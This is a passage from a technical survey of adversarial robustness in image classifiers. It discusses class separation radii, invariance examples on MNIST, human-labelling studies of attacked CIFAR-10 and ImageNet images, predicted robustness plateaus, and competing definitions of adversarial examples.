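The nearest-neighbour classifier scores 18.2% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, where guessing would score 10%, because it measures distances only to the training images. The theorem's classifier also chooses the closest class, but it is always right because it measures the distance to every image that could occur in each class. A test photograph of a car may be at least 0.220 from every training image of another class and still be even further from every training image of a car.

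The random-label check suggests that this happens often. With ten random labels, an image's nearest neighbour usually has a different label, so the average distance to the nearest image with a different label is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any kind. For CIFAR-10, the random-label average is 0.476 and the average with the real classes is 0.479, so images of the same class are barely closer than images of other classes.

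Park and colleagues argue that separation is not enough. They call data "aligned" if the largest distance between two images of the same class is smaller than the smallest distance between two images of different classes, and prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes on aligned data. None of their datasets is aligned, and in all of them the largest ℓ∞ distance within a class is 1.0. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the images.

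Their evidence doesn't establish this, because it shows that one simple classifier does badly when it compares pixels, while Yang and colleagues claim only that some good classifier exists. Alignment also isn't necessary for high accuracy. In ℓ2, MNIST digits of the same class can be more than 13 apart and digits of different classes only 2.40 apart, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier is right 96.9% of the time. Park and colleagues do show that a large separation helps little in finding the classifier that the theorem describes.

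Some published measurements also disagree. For Restricted ImageNet, Park and colleagues report a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.235, while Yang and colleagues report 0.180. Differences in how the two groups resized or cleaned the images might explain this. For CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0 in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 0.067 in ℓ∞. These cannot all describe the same images, since two images at distance 0 in one norm are identical, which makes their distance 0 in every norm. The duplicates that Ding and colleagues found in CIFAR-100 suggest that 0 is right for the uncleaned dataset. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) note that there is no standard way to measure separation on concrete datasets.

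In a more recent measurement, Ding and colleagues compared Tiny ImageNet images by the features that trained networks extract from them, rather than by their pixels. They found that images of different classes were typically far apart. Distances between features can't be converted into a pixel radius, so this result doesn't change the table above.

### Using the half-distance in practice

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, tried using the half-distance directly as a test radius. They were interested in random corruption and not in attacks. For CIFAR-10 they measured a half-distance of 27/255, added random noise of up to that size to every pixel value of the test images, and calculated

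(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

They interpret a negative result as an avoidable loss, because the regions of different classes do not overlap and a perfect classifier would lose nothing. This assumes that the noise leaves the true labels unchanged, which the separation of the examples does not guarantee.

An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 59.3%, a relative loss of 35%. Siedel and colleagues then trained networks on images with different amounts of noise to test whether the half-distance was also a good radius for training.

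| Largest noise in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to 27/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.106 (27/255) | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% |

Training at the half-distance lowered ordinary accuracy by more than five percentage points and did no better on the noisy images than training at 0.07. The highest accuracy in the experiment, 91.96%, came from training at 0.02, less than a fifth of the half-distance, and testing at 0.01. The best training radius for accuracy without noise was 0.01, about a tenth of the half-distance, but the gain over training without noise was not statistically significant in 20 runs. Random noise is much easier to withstand than an attack, so these figures do not give the best radius for training against attacks.

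In a second experiment, Siedel and colleagues used a different type of classifier on two-dimensional points and got the opposite result. Accuracy was highest with training noise of 0.007, nearly twice the half-distance of 0.004, and this time the gain was statistically significant. They suggest that the larger noise caused few conflicts because most points were much further from the other class than the closest pair were from each other. They conclude that the half-distance is of limited use for finding the best training radius.

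## Searching the region for images that people label differently

At a radius of 0.3, the regions around MNIST digits of different classes do not overlap, but a region may still contain images outside the dataset that people read as another digit. Tramèr and colleagues searched for these images. Such an image is an invariance example if a classifier still gives it the original label even though its true label has changed.

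The idea comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018). They built a network whose last layer holds the class scores and enough additional values to reconstruct the input exactly. They combined one image's class scores with a second image's additional values and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it the same 1,000 ImageNet scores as the first. They attributed much of this to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use all of it. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel.

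Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the distance between the two images. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this makes the search trivial, because any digit that the classifier mislabels as an 8 would count as an invariance example for an 8. They therefore require that the altered image lie within ε of the original and that people see a definite new class in it.

### How the search works

For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the search has seven steps:

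1. Take the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%, on the assumption that people will still see the same digits.
3. Pick the result that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
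5. Apply every combination of these clusters to the original, which gives a set of candidates.
6. Use a generative model, which estimates how likely an image is for a given class, to choose among the candidates.
7. Ask people what digit they see.

In one example, the original image is an 8 and the nearest aligned image is a 3. The pixels that differ form three clusters, but changing one cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. On average, leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from their originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels.

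Under ℓ∞ every pixel may change by up to ε, so clusters are unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues chose the target digits in advance (a 7 or a 4 for every 1), found the nearest aligned image of the target, and moved each pixel towards it as far as the radius allowed. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

No step uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any classifier. Reusing them matters because each automated image takes minutes to make and human labels are expensive.

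### The human study

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Images | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | 55% |
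| Automated, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 88% |

Some of the published counts are inconsistent. For ℓ0, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 for 100 images. The text of an earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, gives 48, 34 and 18. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, that version's text gives 14 new labels and 74 old ones, but its table gives 21% new labels. The higher figures may be based on the most common answer rather than on 70% agreement.

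Even 14% is enough to show that a radius can pass the dataset test but fail this one. A radius of 0.3 is below MNIST's half-distance of 0.37, but the region of that size around a sizeable minority of digits contains an image that people read as a different digit.

The true shares are probably higher because a failed search, like a failed attack, doesn't prove that the region contains no image that people would label differently. At 0.4, hand editing succeeded more than twice as often as the automated search, so the automated search must miss many such images.

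Hand editing was also far more effective at a radius of 0.4 than at 0.3. If an editor dims a white stroke by ε and brightens the black background around it by ε, the contrast between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. This is 0.4 at a radius of 0.3 but only 0.2 at a radius of 0.4, which may explain why the small increase in radius made it so much easier to hide one digit and draw another.

### What classifiers answered

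Tramèr and colleagues next tested six classifiers on the automatically generated images that people labeled differently from the originals. In the table, robust accuracy is the usual measure of accuracy under attack, and agreement is the share of these images that the classifier labeled as people did.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
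|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks of 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two classifiers with high robust accuracy at 0.3 did not agree with people on any of the changed images. This follows almost directly from their robustness, since they rarely change their answer inside the region.

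The other rows are harder to interpret. ABS, ℓ0 Sparse and the network trained on ℓ2 attacks have almost no ℓ∞ robustness, but they still agreed with people less often than the undefended network, so ℓ∞ robustness can't be the whole explanation. The percentages at 0.3 are also based on only 21 images. The undefended network's lead may depend on which undefended network is used. In the earlier version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the changed ℓ∞ images and scored 54% on the ℓ0 images, slightly below ABS at 58%.

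Training one kind of network at different radii gives a better comparison. As the training radius rose from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. This harm also extends past the training radius. Training at 0.2 gave almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3 (6% robust accuracy), but it made the network worse than an undefended one on invariance examples at 0.3 and 0.4. A smaller training radius therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

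*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives an extreme example of a classifier that is robust for the wrong reason. The classifier first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Because MNIST pixels are already nearly binary, this step erases most changes smaller than 0.5 and makes the classifier highly robust under ℓ∞. But it also erases changes that matter to people, so a 1 and an altered copy that people read as a 4 can become the same image and get the same label.

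### A proof at radius 0.4

Huan Zhang and co-authors trained an MNIST network and proved that its robust accuracy was at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automatically generated images at that radius, and it gave the original label for 96% of them. Its label matched the one people chose for 63% of the images according to the paper's results, or 60% according to its introduction. The 63% figure fits the human study better, since people saw a new digit in 37% of these images and the network almost never changed its answer.

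The network's labels matched people's on 12% of the hand-made images, about as often as random guesses among ten digits would. The match rate would also be 12% if the network kept every original label while people changed 88% of them.

The proof correctly shows that for 87% of test digits x with label y, the network classifies every image within 0.4 of x as y. Calling this "87% robust accuracy" assumes that y is also the true label of all those images.

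This assumption appears to be false for most test digits. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, at least 88% of test digits have an image of another class within 0.4. The proof covers 87% of test digits, so at least 75% (87 + 88 − 100) must be in both groups. For each of these digits, the proof guarantees that the network makes a mistake somewhere in the region.

### When distance and labels disagree

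Tramèr and colleagues argue that a badly chosen radius is only part of the problem. They call a distance "aligned" with people's labels if, for every image, all the images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. (Park and colleagues use the same term for a condition that covers only the images in a dataset.) The usual norms are not aligned in this sense.

The earlier example of inputs on a line shows what follows. People label everything below 0.3 as A and everything from 0.3 upwards as B. For the example at 0, the nearest B is 0.3 away, while an input at −5 is an A at a distance of 5. Whoever chooses a radius for the region around 0 then has two options:

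- If the radius is below 0.3, the region doesn't reach −5. A classifier can be right throughout the region and still answer B at −5, which makes it too sensitive to a change that doesn't affect the label.
- If the radius is 0.3 or more, the region contains an input that people label B. A classifier that answers A throughout the region is wrong there, which makes it too unresponsive to a change that does affect the label.

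No radius protects against both errors, but a large radius is the more serious problem because it forces the classifier to make a mistake, whereas a small one only fails to detect some mistakes. A classifier that agrees with people everywhere would pass the test at every radius below 0.3. The argument shows that passing the test is not enough to make a classifier reliable, but it gives no reason to avoid small regions.

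A single imperfect classifier can have both faults. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes a task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the label depends on which sphere a point lies on. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An ordinary attack can slide a point along the outer sphere, moving some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one. A search for invariance examples can start on the inner sphere and increase only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. Neither method finds errors when it starts from the other sphere.

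An aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance could keep one example of each class and give any new image the label of the closest example. This classifier would never be wrong, because alignment guarantees that the closest example has the right label. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this distance is aligned.

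The lemma shows that there is no easy way to find a perfect distance. Other distances may still match people's labels better than ℓ∞ or ℓ2 do, and a small enough radius may still keep the label constant around a particular image. The label stays constant as long as no image of another class lies within ε of that image, which is a much weaker condition than alignment.

### Why over-robust classifiers score well on test data

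The certified network does well on MNIST's test images even though it ignores changes that people care about. This is partly because MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their invariance examples. If the test set contains none, misclassifying them doesn't lower the network's test accuracy.

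The classifier also needs some feature that predicts the label and survives large changes. Tramèr and colleagues show how this can happen in a toy model with two classes, z = +1 and z = −1. Each input has these values:

- x₁ is z/2. People label the input by the sign of x₁ alone, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/2 alters the true label.
- x₂ is either +1 or −1, and it equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
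- The remaining values are noisy and only weakly related to z.

The value of k is large among all possible inputs. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people who build datasets tend to remove unusual inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class about 99% of the time.

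On this dataset, a classifier that uses only x₂ is about 99% accurate. Its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is also about 99%, because x₂ is always +1 or −1 and a change smaller than 1 can't reverse its sign. The full model includes a few wrong labels, which would lower both scores slightly. But changing x₁ by a little over 1/2 changes the input's true label without affecting the classifier's answer, so at a radius of 0.99 an attacker can make the classifier disagree with people on every input.

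A classifier that uses only x₁ agrees with people everywhere, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.99 is zero. Training for robustness at that radius, or ranking classifiers by their robust accuracy there, would therefore favor the classifier that uses x₂. At any radius below 1/2, the classifier that uses x₁ is also robust, so x₂ no longer has an advantage.

Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels in a digit as a real counterpart of x₂. They presume that this number is a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST. Because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 leave the count of pixels above 1/2 mostly unchanged.

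### Remedies in training

One possible remedy in the toy model is to vary x₂ at random in the training data, so that a classifier has to rely on x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by training networks on digits that they had first rotated and shifted slightly and then attacked under ℓ∞.

The networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples at 0.4, but high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to achieve. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this, because the rotated and shifted digits bring images of different classes closer together, and a network can't classify them all correctly if it must give the same answer throughout a large region around each. The remedy is only partial, because networks trained at large radii still did worse on invariance examples than an undefended network.

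Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried the more direct approach of training on invariance examples. They made 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. The researchers then tested a small MNIST network on ordinary attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and on 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

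| Training | Unmodified digits | Ordinary attacks | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On attacks, then on invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both recovered more than half of the accuracy on hand-made images that was lost by training on attacks, but it reduced robustness to ordinary attacks by about ten points. No method was more accurate on the hand-made images than ordinary training. Rauter and colleagues calculate that training on both gives the best overall accuracy if invariance examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks a network faces.

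The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues trained the attack-trained network further using the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy fell to 28.0% on the hand-made images and 17.4% on ordinary attacks. They conclude that the algorithm often gets the labels wrong. This fits the human study, in which people gave most of the automated ℓ∞ images their original label.

The two kinds of training can also conflict. If an invariance example lies within 0.3 of the training digit it came from, training on attacks pushes the network to give it the old label, while training on invariance examples pushes the network to give it the new one. A smaller region around that digit would remove the conflict, but Rauter and colleagues leave other radii to future work. They also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one small network, and that accuracy fluctuated during training.

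### Whether MNIST is a special case

These results come from MNIST, which is unlike most image collections. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* calls it a poor choice for studying adversarial examples because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. Tramèr and colleagues say they used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. They expect the same conflict on other datasets once classifiers become robust enough there.

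This is a fair defence of the argument, but the radius of 0.3 used for MNIST is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A high rate of changed labels on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that labels would often change for photographs at the smaller radius.

Researchers have found similar behaviour outside images. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, partly by their links. They generated graphs from a known statistical rule, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after its links changed, without human judges. For most nodes, the usual limits on the number of changed links allowed many graphs in which the most likely class was different. Every graph network they tested kept its old answer for many nodes even after the most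 likely class had changed. Giving the networks the known labels of other nodes at prediction time significantly reduced this over-robustness without lowering accuracy or ordinary robustness. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) addresses the same problem in text, where an antonym or an added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing a model's answer. It proposes training against both this failure and the opposite one, in which a model's answer changes although the meaning stays the same.

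Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four classifiers of ImageNet photographs, trained to be robust within a radius of 4/255, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed, such as one labeled a lion by one and a race car by the other, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

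The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and a participant had to agree with one of them. More informatively, none of the four classifiers agreed with people much more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often. The pictures illustrate the other half of Tramèr and colleagues' dilemma, in which a classifier can still make mistakes outside a small region. They are not invariance examples, because they did not have to lie within 4/255 of any photograph.

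Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images until they looked like coloured noise, while the network's prediction stayed the same, with almost complete confidence. Training on ordinary attacks did not prevent this. The altered images no longer belong to their original class or to any other, and the largest changes measure about 16 in ℓ2, 32 times the usual radius. Evidence that people can't recognise the images is limited, since Borji tested only five people and relied mainly on a second network, which still recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered images.

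None of these studies shows how often people's labels change inside the usual region around a photograph. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports two CIFAR-100 images, attacked within 8/255, that a lecture audience also assigned to the new class when choosing from a short list.

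## Checking CIFAR-10 images attacked at the standard radius

Fort's lecture audience judged only two pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had people label 2,629 CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They classed 727 of these as invalid, meaning the image no longer shows the class it is scored against.

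### Where the images came from

The images came from an attack on the team's best network. The team had trained it for robustness at 8/255 with 300 million computer-generated pictures, many of them used more than once. The network classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in standard AutoAttack. The first two repeatedly move the pixel values in the direction that most increases the network's error, and undo any part of the change that exceeds the radius. One pushes the image away from its correct class, and the other towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes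 that help the attack.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, one face-recognition network in the same paper was 88.8% accurate under Square but only 0.9% accurate under each of the first two attacks, and its overall robust accuracy was zero.

### What people saw

Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked images on which the network had failed. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

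On average, people chose the original class for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. A single low-confidence correct answer was not enough, because unsure labellers were often right, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

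The invalid images fell into two groups. For a "deceptive" image, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In one example the attack made a horse look like a dog, and in another it made a cat look like a bird. The remaining invalid images were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

| Result under attack | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct (not shown to people) | 7,371 | 73.7% |
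| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 280 | 2.8% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 440 | 4.4% |

Only the deceptive images show that a label can change to another class within the radius. The test image behind each one has a label-change distance of at most 8/255, even though CIFAR-10's half-distance between classes is about 27/255. An ambiguous image has no true label, so it gives no information about the distance to another class, but it still breaks the assumption that the original label holds throughout the region.

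Most of the network's failures were nevertheless genuine mistakes. Of the 2,629 attacked images, 72% still showed their original class by the team's rule.

### The new score and the estimate for people

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test set and recalculated the network's robust accuracy:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%.

The score could only rise, because the check for invalid images covered only the network's failures. The correction is also specific to this network, since an attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently, and might leave some of the 727 recognisable while making others invalid.

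Some of the regions around the other 7,371 images may also contain pictures that people would put in another class, as the MNIST study found even for a provably robust network. So the share of CIFAR-10 regions that contain an invalid image could be well above 7.27%.

The team also estimated how accurate people would be on the whole attacked test set. The three labellers were right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images on average. Adding the other 7,371 gives

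(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

This assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, although nobody showed them those images. The assumption is generous, since people mislabel some clean CIFAR-10 images too. Bartoldson and colleagues also caution that the figure does not measure human robustness. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have found more confusing images within the same radius.

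However, the attack did not cause all of the human errors. If people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images, they would have misread about 11% to 15% of the clean versions, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. By this calculation, the attack accounts for about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points between the estimate and 100%.

According to the paper's summary, the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images, which matches the average human error. But the paper's own validity rule gives 7.27%.

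### The predicted plateau

The same paper predicts that the robust accuracy of networks will level off near 90%, however large they become. The prediction comes from more than 200 training runs with networks of different sizes and different amounts of generated training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this formula to the networks' loss, a measure of error that combines performance on clean and attacked images:

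L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of network parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. Increasing N or D shrinks one of the first two terms towards zero but does not change E.

If the generated images were as good as real ones, E would be 0.48. The team converts loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss. At a loss of 0.48, the predicted accuracy plateau is 89.8%.

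The exact figure depends on the formula. A second formula in the paper, which better fits the runs on poor-quality images, gives an E of 0.52 and so a plateau of about 86.8%. The first formula gives about 83.8% with one of the best image generators the team used. All these figures are for an attack weaker than AutoAttack, and accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about one point lower. The plateau is also extrapolated far beyond the team's experiments. The team estimates that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used to train their best network.

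Bartoldson and colleagues take the match between the plateau and the 90.46% for people as support for both. The match is suggestive, because a network that classified images as people do would also fail on the deceptive ones. But E includes all error that more parameters and data do not remove, some of which may come from the training method or the type of network. The human estimate also depends on which network the team attacked, and it could not have been below 73.71%, because it counts all the network's successes as human successes.

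Some classifier could still give every test image's original label throughout its region, including on invalid images, because 8/255 is far below the half-distance. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images came close to doing this. Such a classifier would score almost perfectly but disagree with people about the deceptive images. The human study therefore suggests a limit for classifiers that agree with people, but it does not support the paper's broader claim that perfect robustness is impossible.

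### Weaknesses of the human study

Only three people labelled the images, and all of them belonged to the team that ran the study. One person's confident answer could decide whether an image was valid, even if the other two confidently saw something else, so more labellers might move the total in either direction. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put some of the images in an online quiz for other people to label.

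The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 test images before any attack, and these make up almost a quarter of the 2,629. Some were probably unclear or wrongly labelled. The validity rule doesn't depend on what people said about the clean versions, so an image that nobody could recognise before the attack would still count as invalid. Counting only images that people recognised before the attack would give a better estimate of how often the attack itself made an image invalid.

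CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so changing a few pixels can alter the outline of an ear or a beak. The rate of invalid images may be lower for larger photographs attacked at the same radius.

The attack also targeted a robust network. Such attacks tend to produce recognisable features of another class, so the study is a poor guide to how often attacks on ordinary networks change the label. The choice of network doesn't weaken the evidence about the region, because the region contains the same images whichever network is attacked.

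### Larger photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on ordinary and robust networks. They altered 224-by-224-pixel photographs, limiting the ℓ2 size of each change, and showed each one for a fifth of a second. The 119 participants then chose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

Changes designed to fool a robust network had a large effect on people, while changes of the same size designed to fool an ordinary network had very little. With the robust network's changes at an ℓ2 size of 30, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Some of these choices may have been guesses, because participants had to pick one of nine classes. A second experiment gives better evidence that people saw something new. When the researchers steered each image towards a particular class,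 people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

Brief viewing does not seem to explain the result, since the disruption was similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing.

An ℓ2 size of 30 is ten times the common robustness radius of 3, although it is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. At this resolution, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 12.2, and the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 allows at most 6.1. Changes designed to steer people towards a chosen class began to have a measurable effect at a size of about 9. The study therefore shows that robust networks can be used to find surprisingly small changes that alter what people see, but not that labels often change at the usual ImageNet radii. Networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, like Bartoldson's,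 were much less effective at steering people than those trained for ℓ2.

Attacks that carry over from robust networks to people don't prove that the networks see as people do. Reznik and colleagues point out that this can happen even if networks and people agree only partly, and they found many disagreements using their own pictures.

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ordinary networks and much shorter viewing times. They altered ImageNet photographs by 32/255 in ℓ∞, four times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

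People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. To check whether added noise alone explained this, the researchers also tested images with each change flipped upside down before it was added. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on the attacked images than on those with the flipped change. In another test, both answer choices were wrong, and people chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

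Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they had fooled people rather than changed the images' true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. To support this, they mainly invite readers to look at the pictures, but they also cite an email survey of 13 participants. They also print one photograph, which was not part of the experiment, of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. A change of 8/255 made it look more like a dog, even to a viewer with plenty of time.

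A radius that seems safe in one experiment may not be safe in another. People with enough time could generally still recognise large photographs altered by 32/255 to fool ordinary networks. But Bartoldson's team could not recognise some small images altered by only 8/255 to fool a robust network.

### Robust accuracy by late 2026

Progress at 8/255 has slowed since the human study. On RobustBench, the network Madry and co-authors published in 2018 scores 44.04%, the best network from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07%. Bartoldson's network is still first at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first.

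The highest published score that a stronger attack hasn't since lowered appears to be 74.97%, which is not on RobustBench. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports this score for a different type of network trained for much longer than usual. MeanSparse, a modified version of Bartoldson's network, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%. The 74.97% is likewise only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy of Wu and Song's network.

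A smaller network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) has 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255. AutoAttack therefore needs a change larger than 2/255 for most of the images on which it succeeds at 8/255.

The best score is still about 15 points below the estimated human score. Invalid images can't explain most of the remaining failures unless they are much more common for newer networks than for Bartoldson's.

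Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study with outside labellers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) says the earlier work showed the plateau near 90%, although no network has come close to it. The nearest extension is Fort's lecture demonstration, in which the audience saw a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Fort reports that successful attacks on his classifier affected human perception in this way "not infrequently", but gives no count.

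## Deciding whether a misclassified image is an adversarial example

Bartoldson and colleagues had to recalculate their network's score because the usual definition of an error doesn't take into account what the changed image shows. Whether this affects a score depends on the radius. In the earlier example of inputs on a line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.3, as people do, correctly answers B at 0.35. If the region around the example at 0 has a radius of 0.2, the input at 0.35 lies outside it and doesn't affect the score. If the radius is 0.4, the input lies inside the region and counts as an adversarial example, even though B is correct.

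### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Let x be the original image, x′ a changed image within ε of it, h(x) the classifier's answer and c(x) the true label. The changed image is an adversarial example under

- prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the answer differs from the classifier's own answer at the centre
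- constant in the ball, if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the centre's true label
- exact in the ball, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer differs from the true label of the changed image itself.

The last two names come from *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023). "Ball" is the mathematical word for such a region.

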